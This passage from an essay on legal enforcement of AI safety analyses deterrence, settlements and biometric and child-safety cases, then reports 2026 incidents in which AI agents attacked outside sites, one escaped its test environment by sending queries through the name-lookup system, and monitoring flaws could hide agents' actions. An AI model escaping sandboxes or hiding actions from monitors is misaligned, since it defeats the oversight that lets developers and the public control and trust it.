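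Polinsky and Shavell explain that private suits work well when victims know who harmed them, which is why accident law relies on such suits. When victims do not know, public investigators have to find out. Private suits therefore work better for companion chatbots, whose users can read the evidence, than for safety frameworks.

Public and private enforcers can also compensate for each other's mistakes. Clopton (2016), in *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, argues that overlapping authority is useful if lawmakers fear that one kind of enforcer is missing good cases or settling them for too little. If Larkmoor faced both the class action and the $100 million penalty, its expected sanction would be $14.8 million, which is closer to the $20 million of harm than the expected sanction from either alone.

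But the sum could be too large. Clopton accepts that duplicate suits can use up the gains and proposes that courts deduct what a company has already paid. Dishman, in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, observes that enforcers tend to pursue the same large companies. OpenAI faces suits from at least ten states, an FTC investigation and a private suit to freeze its research. A small company with an equally dangerous chatbot offers enforcers less money and publicity, so its q may stay low.

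Limits on private and public enforcement can leave some violations that neither addresses. Bornstein makes this argument about federal statutes in *Public-Private Co-Enforcement Litigation*, and arbitration clauses have a similar effect in consumer law. If Larkmoor's contract bans class actions, the 40 percent in the table falls close to zero, leaving only the attorney general's 10 percent. In *After Class*, Gilles and Friedman (2012) proposed that attorneys general take over such cases with help from private lawyers who earn a share of the recovery. The state could then use the lawyers' money and expertise, and the company could not rely on its arbitration clause because the state never signed it.

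### When lawyers choose cases for the fee

According to Engstrom's summary, critics of private enforcement call it overzealous, uncoordinated and democratically unaccountable. Economists have tried to work out when it leads to too many cases.

The best-known argument is the "overenforcement theorem" from Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974). If catching every violation is too expensive, a government can save money by catching fewer and raising the fine. For Larkmoor's $20 million of harm, it could catch one violation in ten and charge $200 million. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine has a reason to spend more on enforcement when the fine rises. If that spending raises the chance of liability to 50 percent, the expected sanction becomes $100 million, five times the harm.

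Landes and Posner thought that antitrust class actions, in which winners collect triple damages, had the essential features of this system. UCL class actions lack them because restitution never exceeds what customers paid and civil penalties go only to public enforcers. The theorem is more relevant to laws that let private plaintiffs recover more than they lost, such as California's chatbot law, which sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. Even for these laws, the theorem assumes that private enforcers bring cases as cheaply as public ones and, in its basic version, that they never win against an innocent company.

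Private plaintiffs can also bring too few cases. In a 1997 article on why people use the courts, Shavell explained that people deciding whether to sue ignore the costs their suit imposes on the defendant and the court, so they may sue when society would be better off if they did not. They also ignore the harm their suit would prevent by making other companies more careful, so they may decide not to sue when society would benefit from the case.

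Lawyers paid a share of the recovery look for cases where it will be large, and those are not always the cases with the most harm. A quarter of a $12 million recovery is $3 million, which will attract good lawyers. If a developer sells a dangerous product to a few customers, a quarter of their refunds may not pay for the first month's work.

The fee also affects when a lawyer settles. If Larkmoor offers the class $4 million soon after the suit begins, the lawyers would receive $1 million for $200,000 of work, a gain of $800,000. If they go to trial, they have a 50 percent chance of winning $12 million, so they can expect a fee of $1.5 million, but the work would cost them $900,000 and leave them $600,000. They therefore prefer to settle, even though the subscribers would get $3 million from the settlement and could expect $4.5 million from a trial.

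A judge has to approve a class settlement and can reject one that is too low, but once the two sides have agreed, neither has a reason to point out its flaws. Settlement weakens deterrence in public cases too. Polinsky and Shavell reason that a company settles only because it expects to suffer less than it would at trial. Companies that know they did unusually great harm gain most, because an enforcer who cannot see how much harm they did will tend to accept an average sum. Settlements also set no precedents, which is a serious drawback when hardly any court has ruled on what an AI developer owes the public.

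### Public enforcers have their own interests

Attorneys general earn salaries rather than fees, but Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argue in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Harvard Law Review) that public enforcers often seek large awards for reasons unrelated to deterrence. California voters created one such reason when they reserved UCL penalties for the offices that enforce consumer protection law. A prosecutor with a small budget may choose a simple case likely to bring in penalties over a difficult one about how a developer contains its AI agents.

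Lemos also compared attorneys general with class action lawyers in *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public*, an earlier article in the Harvard Law Review. Both settle claims for people who never hired them, but few of the rules that protect class members apply to a state's suit. Being elected does not ensure that an attorney general will loyally represent each consumer whose money is at stake.

In *Public Enforcement Compensation and Private Rights*, Cox rejects the comparison between class actions and government cases that compensate consumers, and argues that critics misunderstand when a state's settlement prevents consumers from suing for themselves. Government cases have returned tens of billions of dollars to consumers, investors and employees. Cox proposes reforms only for the two kinds of case in which a state's recovery can damage private claims.

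For AI safety, the conflict over compensation matters less than the choice of cases. Attorneys general could accept a multistate settlement with a large payment and weak safety terms, then publicize the payment, because voters can understand $500 million more easily than a requirement to log the network traffic of a test system. But politics can also help, since attorneys general, unlike class action lawyers, would have to explain to voters why they ignored a well-known AI incident.

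### Harm to people who never paid

Restitution is based on what customers paid, but the worst harms from AI may fall on people who were never customers, and no increase in q can correct this. If Larkmoor sold a biology assistant to 1,000 laboratories at $20 a month, a full refund for a year would be $240,000, even if one laboratory had used the assistant to make a pathogen that killed hundreds of people. Under the formula, the sanction would have to be at least the value of those lives, and more if liability was uncertain.

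Restitution therefore works best where companies already have some reason to be careful, because unhappy customers can leave. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, makes the same distinction for liability in general, finding that market forces help to control accidents that hurt a product's buyers but do much less about catastrophes that hurt others. Still, buyers can respond only to what they can observe. Subscribers cannot check a company's claims about testing, so a suit over false claims helps where the market cannot.

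Civil penalties account somewhat better for harm to people who aren't customers, since a judge can set a higher penalty per violation for serious misconduct. But if the court counts one violation per customer, the maximum for a developer that sold to 1,000 laboratories is $2.5 million.

Compensating third parties is usually seen as the job of tort law, which covers negligence and defective products. A Lawfare article argues that the threat of tort judgments and settlements can push frontier developers toward safer practices, including ones that protect third parties. Tort damages are based on the harm, so the amount a developer pays comes much closer to the harm it caused than it does under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

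Negligence is hard to prove when the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, gives this reason for its model bill, which would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if they were careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar case in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing frontier AI with blasting and keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

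In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it could greatly increase what they pay to insure themselves against injury, leaving them worse off if the added safety was worth less than the added cost. The objection is strongest for common injuries that people insure against anyway, and seems weaker for a disaster that ordinary policies would not cover.

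Even a successful tort suit may recover less than the harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested how mock jurors divide fault when someone uses a generative AI system carelessly and a third person gets hurt. It reports that jurors shifted some of the blame from the company that deployed the system to the user, who usually has less money. If a jury put 60 percent of a $1 million loss on a user who could pay nothing, and the company owed only its own share, the victim would collect $400,000. The paper proposes making the company and the user each liable for the whole sum, so that the victim could collect it from the company.

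### Duties that a company can break without hurting anyone

A sanction can depend on harm or on the dangerous act that might cause it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The law can make the company pay if the tank leaks, or punish it for using the tank. Punishing the act requires a smaller sanction, because the tank may never leak, so the expected harm is less than the harm from an actual spill. But a court may find the expected harm difficult to estimate.

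SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. A developer that skips a promised test therefore breaks the law on the day it releases the model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A private plaintiff can sue under the UCL only if she has lost money or property, which usually hasn't happened by then. Private suits therefore tend to come after the harm, too late to prevent it.

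A business customer that paid more because of a developer's promise may be able to show a loss, and so may a nonprofit that diverted staff. But neither will sue over a breach that the developer keeps secret.

A legislature could drop the loss requirement by letting anyone sue for a fixed sum, but a plaintiff without a concrete injury would still fail in federal court, and a large sum would bring back the overenforcement problem. Allowing more public offices to sue avoids both problems. If California's courts let district attorneys base UCL claims on violations of SB 53, dozens of offices could sue a developer for violating its framework without showing a loss.

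Enforcers would also learn of more violations if companies reported their own. Polinsky and Shavell show that a small discount on the expected penalty is enough to persuade them. If a hidden violation carries a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, Larkmoor expects to lose $10 million by staying silent. It would rather confess and pay $9.9 million, so the state gets the information and gives up almost no deterrence. An early report can also limit the damage. But if the state charges the full $100 million after a confession, a company has a strong financial reason to say nothing.

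### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The formula assumes that the company can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed what happens when it cannot. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because he loses everything in either case. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

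Suppose Larkmoor has assets of $400 million and develops a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $20 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is well worth taking. But Larkmoor can lose at most $400 million. Even if a court was certain to hold it liable, the precaution would cut its expected loss only from $4 million to $2 million. Larkmoor would be spending $20 million to save $2 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

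The wording of the duty can help. Shavell shows that limited assets matter less under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability completely. If Larkmoor grew and had $3 billion, the precaution would cut its expected loss under strict liability from $30 million to $15 million. That $15 million saving is less than the precaution's $20 million cost. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would remove the whole $30 million, so Larkmoor would take it. A duty to follow a safety framework works the same way, since a developer that follows the framework is not liable for breaching the duty.

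Punishing the act of skipping a precaution also helps. If enforcers have a 50 percent chance of discovering that Larkmoor skipped it, a $100 million penalty would match the extra $50 million of expected harm. Larkmoor could pay that even with only $400 million. SB 53 also punishes the act, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty for one violation is $500,000, a fortieth of the price of the precaution. Bad publicity and lost customers would add to the cost, and a court might find many violations, but the statutory penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to spend $20 million.

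The largest developers can pay for ordinary lawsuits, but perhaps not for a rare disaster. Much smaller claims can exceed what a small company is able to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that young companies selling AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, and that many could not pay for the harm they might cause even without those limits.

Several proposals would put more money behind a developer's promises:

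- Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to the company's own. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that it improves safety only if insurers can see how careful the company is, and that such requirements can shut out small companies. Trout recommends a narrow mandate, limited to catastrophic risks and preferably run through a specialized insurer that the leading developers own together.
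- A catastrophe bond pays investors interest but takes their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover losses that insurers refuse and force developers to adopt stricter standards.
- Shared liability would make the other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the idea comes from the associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Lawfare adds that developers would have a reason to monitor one another. They would also be paying for accidents they could not prevent, and the monitoring could raise antitrust questions.

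None of this exists for frontier AI, and a court could not create it in a consumer protection case. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) treats a company's limited assets and its chance of escaping suit as two reasons to regulate an activity directly. The main reason it gives to prefer lawsuits is that a company usually knows more about its own risks than a regulator does. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, which supports the conclusion of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

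### Orders that require a precaution

If a court issues an injunction ordering Larkmoor to run the $20 million precaution, Larkmoor must run it regardless of anyone's estimate of the harm or how much money the company has. Both private and public plaintiffs can seek an injunction, and it can protect outsiders who could never claim restitution. For catastrophic risks, an injunction may therefore be the most valuable remedy the UCL offers.

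An order to obey the law is a weak deterrent. A company that expects nothing worse can save $6 million a year on testing until the order arrives, and keep the money. The threat is stronger if the order might interrupt the business. Taking the chatbot off the market for four months would cost Larkmoor $80 million in revenue, so a 10 percent chance of that adds $8 million to its expected loss, more than a year of testing costs. Subscribers who rely on the chatbot would also lose it for those four months, so a judge would need a good reason to go that far.

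The judge also has to know what to order. A regulator with poor information about risk may require the wrong precaution, and a judge who sees one company in one case is unlikely to be better informed. The judge could reduce this problem by ordering Larkmoor to hire an outside laboratory, give it access before each release and fix the dangers it finds, because the judge would not have to choose the tests.

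## What companies did after being sued

Companies often change their products after a lawsuit, as the deterrence model predicts. But by the time an enforcer sues, the company has usually had a serious incident, bad press and questions from lawmakers, and any of these could explain the change. The effect of lawsuits is easier to judge when private plaintiffs and an attorney general have pursued the same company over the same product. Biometric privacy law provides the closest comparison.

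### Face recognition in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas require companies to get people's consent before collecting biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, people can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they do not need to show any harm beyond the violation itself. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

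Facebook used to scan the faces in users' photos and suggest names for them, and Google Photos groups pictures of the same person. Users in Illinois sued both companies, and Texas sued them later.

| Case | Suit filed | Settlement reached | Amount | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois class action | April 2015 | January 2020, increased that July | $650 million | Face recognition off and stored scans deleted unless the user consented |
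| Facebook (by then Meta), Texas attorney general | February 2022 | July 2024 | $1.4 billion | None, since Facebook had already shut the feature down |
| Google, Illinois class action | March 2016 | April 2022 | $100 million | Face grouping continued |
| Google, Texas attorney general | October 2022 | May 2025 | $1.375 billion | None, according to Google |

Texas's settlement totals are much larger than Illinois's, but Texas also has more than twice as many people. Facebook paid about $50 per resident in Illinois and $45 per resident in Texas. The Google settlements are harder to compare because the Texas one also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

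About 1.6 million Facebook users in Illinois claimed a share of the settlement and received close to $400 each, while the lawyers received $97.5 million. The Texas payments went to the state rather than to users.

Texas settled each case in about two and a half years, roughly half as long as the class actions took. The attorney general could investigate before suing, which may have helped, but he also started after the Illinois plaintiffs had shown that such claims could survive in court and how much the companies would pay to settle them. By then, Texas had left its own law unused for more than a decade.

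The Illinois case did more to change Facebook's product. The settlement, which a judge approved in February 2021, required the company to turn off face recognition for users who had not opted in and to delete the scans of class members who did not consent. In November 2021, days after renaming itself Meta, the company announced that it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the scans of more than a billion people. It cited public concern about face recognition and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It was also under pressure from documents leaked that autumn by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

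Texas sued Facebook three months after the company announced it would shut down its face recognition system, so the $1.4 billion Texas settlement cannot have caused the shutdown. The Illinois lawsuit may have contributed, but its settlement did not require Facebook to give up face recognition, and the company could have kept it for users who agreed.

### Features that two states did not get

When a company offers a feature almost everywhere except in the states with a particular law, the law is the most likely reason. In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching users' selfies with faces in paintings, but the feature was not available in Illinois or Texas. Users had been suing technology companies in Illinois for almost three years by then. Texas had never brought a case under its law, but the prospect of a $25,000 penalty per violation was apparently enough for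 Google to withhold the feature there.

In October 2024, three months after settling with Texas, Meta announced a trial of face recognition to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. The trial excluded Illinois and Texas, along with Britain, the European Union and South Korea. Both kinds of enforcement seem to influence what a company launches. They can also go too far, because people in the excluded states got no benefit from a trial meant to protect people.

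### A private lawsuit that changed an AI company's business

Clearview AI built a face recognition system from billions of photos copied from the internet, and sold it mainly to police forces. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued the company in Illinois in 2020. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed never to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States, and not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The case is a better example of a lawsuit changing an AI developer's behavior than either Texas case, because the settlement itself set the new limits.

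In a separate class action against Clearview, the class accepted a 23 percent stake in the company's future value because Clearview could not afford a payment like Facebook's. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025. More than twenty attorneys general objected, partly because it did little to restrict what Clearview could do. The people whose faces Clearview had copied stood to gain if it sold more face recognition. A developer with few assets can therefore settle a class action without changing its business, as long as the lawyers accept a stake in the company instead of cash.

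### Illinois's limit on damages

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the biometric law each time it scans someone without consent, not only the first time. Employees of White Castle, a hamburger chain, scanned their fingerprints to access pay records and computers. The company estimated that the ruling could cost it more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 employees.

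The court invited the legislature to reconsider, and in August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. The most White Castle's 9,500 employees could now win is:

9,500 × $5,000 = $47.5 million

The legislature cut the maximum damages to less than 1/300 of White Castle's estimate but kept the private right of action. The new maximum is still far more than the cost of asking employees for consent. The amendment would have made less difference to Facebook, because even one $1,000 award to each of the 6.9 million or so class members would have come to about $6.9 billion.

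Private enforcement has also reached many companies that an attorney general would probably ignore. Illinois plaintiffs have filed well over a thousand suits, often against ordinary employers that used fingerprint time clocks. Nobody appears to have measured how often companies in the two states ask for consent, which would be the most direct test of the two systems. The number of lawsuits is a poor substitute, because a high number could mean either that Illinois companies often break the law or that lawyers find the cases profitable.

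### What the states obtained from Meta

The states' case over teenagers on Instagram and Facebook was much closer to the current suits against OpenAI. The states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it designed its platforms to encourage compulsive use and misled the public about the risks. California relied on the federal children's privacy law, its own false advertising law and the UCL, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

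Meta settled state child-safety claims on August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* gave the total as $18 billion, but the attorneys general put it at up to $17.1 billion, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). Both figures exceed the guaranteed minimum, which Deese (2026) reported as $12.1 billion over ten years in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*.

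That is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The settlement is still more than 12 times the size of the next largest big-tech privacy settlement of the past four years, according to *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026), and Meta also held the previous record.

The product changes are unusually specific. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also:

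- stop notifications to teenagers overnight and during school hours
- hide the number of likes from them by default
- offer them a feed that an algorithm has not personalized
- ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery for them
- respond to 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours

Meta also has a year to introduce a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The settlement bars Meta from making further false or misleading statements about its safety features. The settlement needed a federal judge's approval, after which its terms would become a court judgment and be harder to undo than the FTC's order against Rytr.

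Meta made some changes to Instagram before the trial. In September 2024, eleven months after the states sued, it introduced teen accounts that reminded users to leave the app after an hour and muted notifications overnight. The lawsuit was only one possible reason, since Congress was considering a children's online safety bill at the time, and Britain and the European Union had passed new rules for platforms. Teenagers could ignore the reminder, so the 2026 settlement went further by setting a time limit that they cannot lift without a parent.

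Meta's reasons for settling are not clear. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, credited both the evidence emerging at the trial and pending legislation in California. Juries had also found against Meta twice in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection statute, and a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman about $6 million from Meta and YouTube together. The private award was much smaller, but thousands of similar claims were pending.

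### Terms that depend on Meta's rivals

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. In that case, the daily limit for teenagers would fall to one hour, and the nighttime block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

This arrangement reduces a problem with suing one company at a time. If Instagram locked teenagers out at 10 p.m. and TikTok did not, many would switch to TikTok, so Meta would lose users and those teenagers would not sleep more. The clause also gives the states a reason to pursue the other three companies. The states could use the same approach with AI developers. OpenAI has complained that the state suits would bind only one company, and it might accept stricter limits for teenagers if they took effect only once its competitors had the same ones.

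Critics doubt that the Meta settlement will achieve enough. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that it leaves significant problems unsolved. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it does not address infinite scrolling. Meetali Jain, whose organization represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases, objected that it relies too much on parental controls.

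An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never learn how well the changes worked.

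The states gave up only their own claims, so individuals and school districts can continue their suits against Meta even after it pays the states.

### OpenAI's training pauses and Florida's motion

Florida's motion to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails could not have caused OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models. The pause was reported the same week as the motion, but it began earlier.

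| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers its agents attacking Hugging Face |
| Late July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| August 3 | Fifteen states demand that it stop the testing |
| Mid-September | A federal judge returns Florida's suit to state court |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent gets out of its test environment again |
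| September 25 | OpenAI discloses the escape and pauses training |
| September 28 | Florida files its motion |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI did not mention any lawsuit, although a company being sued would have little reason to credit its opponents.

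In the smaller September escape, an agent working on a search task had no permission to use the internet, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI blamed a gap in its network controls. The company promised to resume training only after confirming the gap was closed and testing the system further.

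Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and OpenAI's chief executive had also called for a slowdown. Legal pressure from Florida and the fifteen states may have added to these calls.

Anthropic was not a defendant in any of the state suits, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving its model Claude Mythos 5. A serious incident can evidently be enough to make a leading developer pause, though Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid being sued.

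The timing of Florida's motion probably had as much to do with procedure as with the escape, since the state filed it two weeks after the case returned from federal court. The state used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence, and the company replied that it had already paused (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*).

That reply became much weaker three days after the motion, when OpenAI resumed training. Judges are generally wary of treating a voluntary halt as a reason to refuse an injunction, because the company can start again whenever it chooses. Florida's motion was apparently still pending in early December.

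OpenAI made substantial changes during the second pause. It barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. No court had ordered any of these measures, including the expanded monitoring, which OpenAI had estimated in August used computing power equal to about 20 percent of the activity being monitored.

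Still, OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Florida's request for independent guardrails addresses that gap, since a voluntary pause does not require outside checks.

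### Chatbot companies and minors

OpenAI responded faster to the suit that Adam Raine's parents filed in late August 2025. It announced parental controls for ChatGPT within a week and launched them at the end of September. Also in September, the FTC ordered chatbot companies to explain how they treat minors, and Adam's father testified at a Senate committee hearing. The lawsuit helped cause some of that attention, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

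Character.AI changed its product repeatedly in the year after Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over her son's death. It announced new safety measures the day she sued. Two Texas families sued that December, and within days the company announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25, and it limited them to two hours a day until then.

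Character.AI probably did not impose the ban because of a single lawsuit. It said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. In May, Judge Conway had let Garcia's case proceed, more families had sued in September, and California had just passed SB 243. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off AI companions. The company also had relatively little to lose, since it said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

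Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state suit against Character.AI in January 2026, after the ban and in the same week that news emerged of the company's settlements with several families, including Garcia's. Private plaintiffs had sued much earlier, and only their cases were pending when the company made its most important product change, although several public bodies, including the Texas attorney general's office, were already investigating. The families' settlements did not produce a ruling on whether the chatbots were defective or deceptive.

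Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits were not necessarily the only cause, since the company also competed with much larger developers whose general chatbots can play characters. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and injured people have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Federal law lets a state continue a case to enforce its consumer protection laws and obtain an injunction, although the state cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky could therefore still seek rules on how the chatbots treat children while the families' claims for money were paused.

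### Lawsuits that arrive with everything else

Enforcers tend to sue companies that have already had a public failure, and those companies have the most reason to change anyway. Counting every safety measure that followed a lawsuit would therefore overstate the effect of lawsuits. Studying only the companies that were sued could also understate it, because a developer may quietly delay a risky product after a competitor is sued and leave no public record of the reason.

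Internal documents could help to answer the question. If a trial made public the messages in which OpenAI's managers discussed the September pause, those messages might show whether anyone mentioned the attorneys general. None of the state cases against AI developers has reached that point. Most will probably settle, usually before the public sees much of the evidence. Enforcers could insist on the right to publish key documents when they settle, as the states did with the tobacco companies in 1998.

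A settlement can also show which changes a company accepted because of the case if it names a specific measure, as Meta's does with its two-hour limit. A promise to maintain "appropriate safeguards" would be too vague for this, because the company might have had the same safeguards anyway.
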